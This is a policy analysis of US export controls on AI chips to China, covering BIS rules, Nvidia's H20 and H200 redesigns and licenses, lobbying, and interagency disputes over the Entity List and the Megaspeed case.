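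This design is much safer legally. Congress can tax imports, Section 232 gives the president power to restrict them, and the government charges the same rate whether or not BIS would have granted a license. But BIS requires the chips to pass through the United States, and without that requirement there would be no import to tax. An opponent could argue that the two measures together amount to an export tax collected at a different point. They could also argue that Section 232 is meant for imports that threaten national security, and that chips that stay in the country only long enough for a test neither compete with American production nor make the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The first argument is probably stronger, because courts have usually given presidents broad discretion under Section 232.

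Importers can challenge tariffs in the Court of International Trade, where ECRA's exemption from judicial review would not protect the tariff itself. But the company that pays the tariff also gets permission to sell, so it may have little reason to sue. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips BIS had approved for China had shipped by May 2026, and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments there. With little or no tariff paid on these sales, a court may have nothing to refund. Chinese buyers bear some of the cost, but they would have trouble suing because they do not import the chips into the United States.

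### What only Congress could add

Congress could amend ECRA to cover remote access directly, which would remove most of the doubt about section 744.24 and let BIS regulate the rental of computing power from data centers in Virginia. It could restore ordinary judicial review, so that companies could challenge BIS's broader legal theories without risking prosecution. It could also let BIS charge for the cost of processing licenses, but it could not let BIS take a percentage of export revenue without a constitutional amendment.

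Congress could also take away some of BIS's discretion. BIS can grant licenses under any of its controls, change the review policy or rescind the rule, as it did with the diffusion rule. A statutory ban like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act would last until Congress repealed it. A mistaken ban would therefore be hard to relax, though supporters who distrust the current officials probably see that difficulty as an advantage.

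American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over exports of "covered" AI systems. BIS claimed that authority without a new law in 2025, when it controlled closed model weights, so the bill would mostly protect future controls from court challenges. The bill would also expand what BIS could regulate if lawmakers defined covered systems to include models people use over the internet without downloading.

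None of these changes would reach the laboratory in Texas, because each still depends on a foreign buyer, user or destination. Overseeing domestic training would need a law based on what the company is building. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would expand safety-incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

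## Chipmakers' redesigns, lobbying and information

Chip designers could keep selling to China without a gap in the statute because BIS publishes its limits as numbers, and a designer can build a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia did this three times between 2022 and 2024, and BIS took seven to thirteen months to restrict each new chip. Nvidia clearly moved faster than BIS. Critics see this as proof that the companies also know more than their regulator, but superior knowledge explains only part of what happened.

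### How Nvidia designed around the limits

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached both a computing power score of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the A100's computing power the same, cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold this version as the A800. The chip's connection to the rest of the server added 64 gigabytes per second, for a total of 464. Nvidia then did the same to the H100, cutting its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800.

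The A800 became public in early November 2022, a month after the rules. BIS's August 2022 letter had given Nvidia a head start by restricting chips that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and connection speed. The company could then work out which of the two it would lose less by reducing.

The slower links lengthened training only a little. Suppose a training run on A100s spends a fifth of its time passing data between chips. On A800s that part takes one and a half times as long, so the whole run takes about 10 percent longer. Under the same assumption, a run on H800s takes 25 percent longer than one on H100s. Programmers can recover some of the lost time by moving less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

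In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its die in square millimeters. For the H800:

15,800 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of a restricted one. If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 3,950, below the old limit of 4,800, but would keep the H100's density of 19.4. The agency muddled its explanation a little by telling one commenter that it was keeping the connection test, which does not appear in the new limits.

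The new rule had two tiers. The upper tier covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered less powerful data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies could sell lower-tier chips to China under the 25-day notification exception.

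Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It fell below the lower tier's thresholds by 32 points on TPP and about 10 percent on density, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS before selling it.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sold to China without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | November 2022 to October 2023, about 11 months |
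| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | March to October 2023, about 7 months |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | About March 2024 to April 2025, about 13 months |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Never |

The density limit made the redesign expensive, because Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's for a chip with only 15 percent of its computing power. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in raw speed. But BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. Bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chips must read the model's weights from memory to produce each piece of text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 was therefore poor for training but very good for answering users.

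When BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20. A year earlier, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around her limits to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, 16 months after her warning. Nvidia had a data center chip made for the Chinese market legally on sale for about 24 of the 30 months between October 2022 and April 2025.

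A lack of information cannot explain most of that delay, because anyone could read the A800's specifications in November 2022 and BIS restricted the chip 11 months later. In the meantime the agency had to study whether the chip mattered, answer comments and agree on a text with other departments, while Nvidia had needed only its own engineers and a customer to bring the chip to market.

### What the companies know

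BIS is at a disadvantage in predicting what companies will do next. Nvidia plans its products years ahead and knows which features it could remove without losing buyers. It knows who its customers are, what they ordered, and what they say they would buy instead. It also knows its yields, the share of manufactured chips that work. Makers can often switch off the bad parts of a faulty chip and sell it as a slower product, so yields help determine how cheaply they can offer a reduced version.

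After the October 2022 rules, one commenter told BIS that there was much about supply chains, technologies and economics that the government "does not fully understand". Another argued that companies' own compliance programs reduced the need for new controls. BIS replied that such programs are designed to follow the rules as written. Nvidia's A800, for example, was designed to comply with the October 2022 rules as written.

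BIS can learn some of this from public comments, and companies can mark commercial secrets so that BIS keeps them confidential. But BIS receives comments on interim final rules after it has chosen its limits, and the people who know most usually have a commercial stake in the rules. In 2023, a commenter said the controls had greatly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS acknowledged the risk and asked the public for specific information on what Chinese companies could make. American suppliers that compete with those companies are well placed to answer, but they benefit if BIS believes the competition is strong.

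The technical advisory committees can help BIS before it issues a rule. BIS worked closely with one of them to replace its original measure of computing power, because the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". But consulting the industry also warns it of coming limits, so companies can start designing around them early.

Notifications and license applications give BIS details of actual products and buyers. But a chipmaker can avoid notification by designing a chip below the notification threshold, as Nvidia's H20 shows. BIS can get more information by subpoenaing a company's records when it investigates a violation, but those records mostly reveal what has already happened. It could use surveys under the Defense Production Act to ask about future products, yields and orders. BIS used that power in January 2024 to ask American companies about their use of older Chinese chips,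 so it could probably have asked Nvidia and AMD about their plans for China too.

Congress has had similar trouble. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Semafor, says Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not build a way to locate its chips without entirely new technology. One former staff member said a committee spent six months correcting what the company had told other offices. By December 2026, Huang was telling senators about Nvidia's technology for detecting diverted chips. That technology may differ from the kind Nvidia had said it could not build, and this account is second-hand, but it shows why lawmakers need engineers who can check such claims.

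### The H20 license requirement and its reversal

The Trump administration spent months preparing to restrict the H20, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). In early April 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Two people familiar with the plan said the White House then paused it, and one of them said Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centers. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third person blamed earlier delays partly on a lack of staff at BIS.

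Any hold was short, because on April 9, the day the story appeared, the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, so officials had by then identified what made the chip valuable. Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

Chinese companies anticipated the restriction, and the long public debate gave them time to stock up on H20s. KIOS cites a report that they bought $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of 2025. Much of that was probably orders rather than completed sales, since Nvidia later reported only $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in late April.

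On July 14, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve H20 licenses. AMD received similar assurances about its MI308 chip. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Huang had met Trump the week before. The decision also followed trade talks in which Washington lifted other export controls in return for more Chinese rare-earth minerals. The administration had insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

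In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to the 15 percent revenue share. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

### The January 2026 license policy

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. It has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory, and it is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China.

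BIS put the decision into its regulations on January 15, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips below its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth moved to case-by-case review if the exporter met several conditions:

- **American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use up foundry capacity that American customers need.
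- **Quantity.** The computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers in the same product since it went on sale.
- **Users.** The exporter must rule out military users and list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Testing.** An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described.

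The quantity limit blocks the redesign cycle, at least for this kind of license. Because the limit is half of a chip's American sales, Nvidia cannot build a new chip that scores just under the TPP limit of 21,000 and sell it only in China under this policy. The limit is looser for a chip that has sold well in the United States. It counts all past American sales, so it does not shrink when American buyers move on to newer products.

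But most of these conditions depend on information from the exporter. BIS has no figures of its own on how many H200s Nvidia has sold in the United States or how a foundry would otherwise have used its production lines. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it chose, but auditing them would take people who understand chip production. The laboratory is independent, but it looks only at the chips' performance and cannot find out who will use them in China.

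Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia’s China chip sales* reports that some skeptics said officials might be unable to approve any sales if they applied the conditions strictly. Others said the security guarantees could be ineffective because they would come from Chinese technology companies with links to the military.

### Approvals and shipments

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish license records that are normally secret. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26 percent, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. It is unclear from the records whether BIS refused the rest or had not yet decided.

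The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former White House official Chris McGuire calls this "astonishing" and doubts that Commerce did a serious security review. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because the Pentagon's list does not by itself forbid exports and BIS uses a separate definition of a military user, but BIS evidently did not treat the Pentagon's judgment as decisive.

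Several buyers got approval for 75,000 H200s each, 50% more than the diffusion rule would have allocated to a country such as Poland over three years.

Few of these chips reached mainland China at first. In May 2026, about ten companies had clearance but none had received a chip, according to *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*, a Reuters story in Business Standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing had not let its companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In August, China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, on the condition that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

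Sales then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products, which include the H200, to Chinese customers in the three months to October 25, 2026. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia did not explain why.

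Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because if Nvidia had sold all of them that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of any plausible price. Most of them may have been unsold stock, or the estimate may be wrong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there had already passed the American controls, and Beijing was holding them back.

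What buyers do after delivery is much less clear. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did not know of any company checks on H200s after they arrived. That account comes from a closed hearing and was reported in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, a strongly critical article in The New Republic.

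### Lobbying money and access

Nvidia spent little on lobbying until 2025. It paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024 and spent nearly $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's total for 2025 at $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total. Nvidia's lobbying filing for the last quarter of 2025 listed export rules and the Chip Security Act, a bill on locating exported chips, among its subjects.

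These sums are small for the industry, where Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025 and Amazon $17.9 million. The 2025 total is also about 0.2 percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales in China in one quarter of 2026.

Companies that favor strict chip controls also spend money on lobbying. Anthropic, an AI developer that has publicly argued for such controls, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Export controls were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its lobbyists met Commerce officials. Spending alone would not have given Nvidia a clear advantage by then.

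Lobbying disclosure reports leave out much of what critics complain about. They give a total and a list of subjects, but not how much a company spent on each or what its lobbyists asked for. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying does not have to register, so Huang's dinners and meetings with the president do not appear. The New Republic reports that Huang told House members in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the H200 decision. That is more than five times the company's lobbying total for 2025. The timing does not prove that the gift influenced the decision.

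The best evidence of access concerns the license conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a House committee summary of Teter's testimony. According to the summary, Commerce shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for their views. The companies sent back edits, and at Kessler's request Teter joined a call with several agencies to present their position. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants, and that the result was a lengthy and robust set.

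Asking an applicant whether it can meet a condition is sensible, because a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a refusal. Asking the buyers whom the condition is supposed to restrain, through a seller who profits if they agree, is much less usual. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of the Semafor report, Nvidia also wanted sellers to have to vet only buyers of more than tens of thousands of chips, up from a few thousand, and Teter told officials that Trump "wants this to go fast". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

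Nvidia has also lost some of these fights, though it won one in December 2025, when congressional leaders kept the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called its exclusion a massive victory for the company. Seven weeks later, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports to China, despite White House opposition. By December 2026, leaders had cleared three chip measures for the next defense bill.

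### Knowledge, pressure or agreement

Nvidia's superior knowledge of its chips explains the redesigns better than it explains the later policy changes. BIS did not foresee in 2022 that slower links between chips would matter so little, or in 2023 that Nvidia would make up for lost computing power with memory. But by April 2025, officials understood the H20 well enough to restrict it based on its memory and links. New information about the chip was not the reason they reversed that decision three months later.

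Knowledge may have mattered more to the H200 decision, because that decision depended on how Chinese buyers would behave. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that White House officials thought sales would slow Huawei by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips and software. They planned to let approved buyers have chips about 18 months behind the best American ones. Nvidia knows those buyers far better than BIS does, and it benefits if officials overestimate Huawei. Gregory Allen of CSIS disagreed with the officials, telling Albergotti that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because export controls had cut the company off from the best manufacturing.

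Officials may simply have believed the White House argument, but it fits only some of their choices well. It fits their decisions to keep Blackwell chips off the market and to approve only a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to export. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 also suggests that Chinese leaders think American chips could weaken their own industry. But if the aim was to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, renting them chips in Malaysia would do that while leaving the hardware outside China. Yet the January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' sites abroad, and in November BIS restricted the rentals too. The administration could reply that it can count and tax sales to China more easily than rentals in Malaysia, but that is mainly an argument about control and revenue.

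The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from officials' sincere beliefs, because Huang had spent months making the same argument to them and they could have honestly come to believe it. The timing of the H20 reversal doesn't help much either, because it came just after both Huang's July 2025 meeting with Trump and trade talks that Bessent openly linked to the restrictions. Nvidia's lobbying also grew sharply in the year a new president took office, so the company's better results may have come from the change of administration.

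The license conditions are a better test than the sales themselves. The House committee could compare BIS's early drafts with the final versions and with the edits Nvidia passed on. If BIS raised the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, a wish to keep Chinese buyers on American technology would not explain the change well, since buyers who pass the vetting can still buy.

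## Who decides on chip exports

Nvidia lobbied the president as well as the Commerce Department, with good reason, because BIS does not decide alone. Under ECRA the commerce secretary controls exports on the president's behalf, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS writes the rules and issues the licenses. But in 2025 the treasury secretary announced the suspension of a BIS rule, and in November 2026 he complained on television that Commerce had not blacklisted a suspect company. Two days later BIS issued a rule and said the Treasury had helped write it. BIS may therefore have less control over chip exports than it appears to, and may sometimes only write down what others have decided.

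### Votes and appeals

Any reviewing department can appeal a disputed license as far as the president. Suppose an exporter wants to send 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Defense recommends refusal, while State and Energy recommend approval. The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, considers their views and decides alone. Defense then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. If Defense loses there, it can appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. Few departments would involve a cabinet secretary over one shipment, so the Commerce official's decision probably stands in most ordinary cases.

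Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury vote on additions to the Entity List through the End-User Review Committee. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, and a department that loses a vote can appeal. The committee's chair works in the Export Administration branch of BIS, which BIS (2021) listed as the contact for questions about a typical round of listings. A listing has no legal effect until BIS issues it as a rule.

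The other departments can use these rights only if they know what is in an application. GAO found in its 2025 audit that Defense, Energy and State could not readily access all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. A Defense analyst could therefore recommend approval without seeing information BIS already had about the buyer.

Officials from the reviewing departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions that everyone had agreed on, without consulting the other departments. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard licensing provisions. That is plausible, since a reviewer could easily ask for something the regulations already require. But a department may agree to a sale only because of a condition, and once it has agreed, it has no dispute to appeal if BIS later removes that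 condition. BIS relies on license conditions to keep the H200s it licenses for China away from military users.

GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing a license condition and agree with them on written guidance for using conditions. Commerce accepted both recommendations but plans no further response. BIS therefore seems to have more control over ordinary licenses than the formal procedure suggests.

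### The Affiliates Rule

BIS had much less control over its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The bureau issued the rule on September 29, 2025, and said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that it was closing "a significant loophole". It also told exporters to treat a listed company's significant minority stake as a warning sign that called for more checks. The ownership test copied one the Treasury has long used for economic sanctions.

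The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On October 9, China announced export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. On October 30, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a Fox Business interview that the United States would suspend the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) noted that the news did not come from BIS, which had issued the rule. A White House fact sheet followed on November 1, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its rare-earth controls worldwide, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

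Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) noted that the suspension applied to every country, although the deal was with China. For example, the rule also stopped applying to unlisted subsidiaries of companies in Pakistan that BIS had put on the list in 2021, even though Pakistan was not a party to the talks.

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to extend their truce to January 10, 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). On November 5, BIS extended its one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. In its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the agency again relied on its exemption from advance notice and classed the change as "not significant." Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through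 January 10, 2027* (2026) found that BIS had given no substantive reason and had not considered the public comments it had collected on the rule.

On November 9, Beijing also extended the suspension of its own measures, including export controls on 16 American organizations, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Affiliates Rule will take effect on January 10 unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule. National Law Review advises exporters to prepare, but says the timing may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

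A president can reasonably trade an export control for rare earths, and this may have been a good bargain, since American manufacturers need the minerals. But BIS had justified the rule by saying that listed companies could use subsidiaries to get around the list, which was as true in November as in September. The bureau's judgment of the security risk did not decide whether the rule stayed in force.

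### Thirteen months without a new name

BIS also stopped adding companies to the Entity List. It made its last additions before the pause on October 9, 2025, according to Warren. China announced its rare-earth controls the same day. BIS did not add another company until November 2026. Reuters called this the longest gap in more than a decade, in a report that The Business Times published as *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

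At the fiscal 2023 rate of 465 additions a year, BIS would have added about 520 names in that time. The totals for 2022 and 2023 were unusually high because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so some decline was likely. That does not explain a fall to zero, particularly because officials had candidates to add. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as national security risks.

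Warren's July letter to Lutnick and Kessler gives two accounts of why BIS did not add the companies. She cites reports that BIS refused to add them, but also quotes a Politico article that says the administration "blocked" BIS from doing so. If BIS refused, its leaders failed to use a power they had, but if the White House blocked it, the staff may have done their work and been overruled.

Warren also asked whether the End-User Review Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were still meeting regularly. This matters because State and Defense can outvote Commerce only if the committees meet. Confusingly, she wrote that there had been no additions since October 2025, but one of her questions refers to "four additions" in 2026. She probably meant the four Federal Register notices that BIS had issued that year.

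### Chips for the Emirates

In July 2026 the bureau instead relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates. Warren wrote that BIS had changed the country's status under the EAR and given G42, an Emirati AI company, "license-free access to advanced AI chips" despite reported concerns about diversion to China. She also noted that Emirati officials and organizations had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures.

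That is a serious charge, but the order of events does not show that the money influenced the decision. The administration also had an ordinary commercial reason to approve these sales, because it wanted Gulf governments to buy American chips and invest in the United States.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review export license applications, so when BIS drops the license requirement for a country, they no longer review each sale. BIS also loses the chance to attach conditions. The other departments may be able to object only to the rule that changes the country's status.

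According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored older license requirements for three groups of countries. If Holland & Knight is right that the Emirates are among the destinations that newly need a license, BIS closed this route about four months after opening it.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, is the best evidence of how a decision can stall. Commerce and the Justice Department gave their side in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which the Associated Press describes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, published in The Korea Times. Most of the critics' account comes from unnamed officials, who spoke chiefly to Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*.

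| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into possible export violations | Commerce and Justice |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement check its sites | Commerce and Justice |
| Fall 2025 | White House and intelligence officials start pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act | Unnamed officials |
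| May 2026 | Lutnick receives a memo on Megaspeed from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser | Unnamed officials |
| November 5, 2026 | Bessent asks Lutnick, at a White House meeting, why Megaspeed is not on the Entity List | Unnamed officials; Commerce denies it |
| November 13, 2026 | Bessent complains about the delay on CNBC | Bessent |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Commerce |

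Bessent complained that Treasury and three other agencies had for months favored blacklisting Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took this to mean that only Commerce had the power to act.

The committee's rules do not give Commerce that power. If all five departments had voted, State, Defense and the Treasury would have had a majority. If the Treasury had not taken part, State and Defense would have needed Energy's vote as well. The trade representative's office, the fourth agency on Bessent's list, has no vote. Commerce, which chairs the committee, may not have brought the case to a vote, or the committee may have voted and Commerce did not publish the result. The other departments may also never have formally asked for a vote. Bessent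 did not say which had happened, and he told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

Reports of the November 5 meeting differ on how Lutnick responded to Bessent. Curi and Caputo wrote that Lutnick said he did not know why Megaspeed was not on the list and would look into it. The Business Times, citing another account from Axios, reported that he appeared to agree with Bessent about export controls but said he needed to check with Trump. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer called the reported exchange "false" and said the two men had no such conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

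When other officials raised Megaspeed in earlier meetings, Kessler had reportedly told them it was "a decision for the secretary". If these reports are accurate, Kessler deferred to Lutnick, and Lutnick deferred to the president. Yet Axios also reported that Trump had authorized a crackdown on suspected diverters three times in 2026, the last time on the day of that meeting.

Commerce says that it had been pursuing Megaspeed all along, that its agents had requested records and visited the company's sites, and that the Justice Department had then taken over the criminal case. This partly answers the press reports that Kessler stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened, because a case can leave one agency when another takes the lead. Commerce could also point to Megaspeed's denials. The company said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia had found no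 evidence of illegal chip transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. On November 12, Megaspeed said it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*.

Foreign governments had not established the facts either. On November 10, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry had received no evidence that the company's Malaysian subsidiary had broken local law. By the end of that week, the ministry was investigating whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left the country. Singapore's police were still investigating possible false declarations about servers that had passed through the city.

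None of this explains why Commerce did not list the company. The committee needs only a reasonable belief that a company poses a significant risk, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. A listing would hardly have tipped off Megaspeed, which had known about the investigation since at least June 2025. Nvidia's refusal to sell helped, but a listing would also have required other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers, to get a license.

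Trump offered a simpler explanation on November 16, suggesting that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. He added, "I understand both sides of it." Unnamed officials had already given Axios the same reason. Concern about the trade truce is therefore the best-supported explanation, which makes it harder to blame Lutnick alone. The White House had said on November 12 that Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. If the president shared the concern about Beijing, part of Bessent's complaint was about the president's policy.

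That policy was hard to follow in any case. According to the Associated Press, Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should not receive Nvidia chips "above H100s". The Hindustan Times quoted him as saying "A100s". Either limit would have ruled out the H200s that BIS had approved for China with Trump's public support.

Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent's interview, and the license requirement also covers its affiliates, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a subsidiary is covered only if BIS names it, so BIS presumably named these affiliates. There is no sign in the public account that the evidence changed much in those ten days. But by then Nvidia's chief executive had resigned and returned, and members of both parties were demanding action, so leaving Megaspeed off the list had become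 politically damaging.

### A rule written by the Treasury

On November 15, two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released its remote access rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, whose staff coordinates security policy in the White House.

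Other departments often shape BIS rules. White House staff contributed much of the thinking behind the October 2022 chip controls, and BIS normally negotiates its drafts with State, Defense and Energy. But agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their rules. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this rule. The statement credits the Treasury, and it also identifies the department for Beijing and the chip industry to blame. BIS did not explain why it included the statement.

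The public dispute is more likely to have affected the rule's timing and who controlled the final draft than to have produced the idea for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that the administration had been working on such a measure for some time. Officials had reportedly held off for a year on listing one Singapore company because they feared Beijing's reaction, yet BIS released this far broader restriction just before Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. This suggests that the fear of escalation depended partly on who was making the decision.

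The Treasury still needed BIS to issue the rule because only Commerce can amend the EAR. BIS will also have to answer the public comments, decide the license applications and investigate violations. It will do so under a legal theory it seems to have doubted, since it had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The outside authorship may also explain some of the rule's unclear parts, such as whose rentals count toward the limit on computing power. But BIS has also made mistakes in its own drafting, as it did with memory chips in December 2024.

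### Power to delay

BIS was never meant to be independent of the president. Unlike members of some regulatory commissions, the under secretary has no fixed term protecting him from dismissal, and ECRA lists foreign policy among the reasons for export controls. Some political direction is therefore proper. An export agency that ignored trade talks could provoke Beijing into cutting off minerals that American factories need, and voters could not remove its officials.

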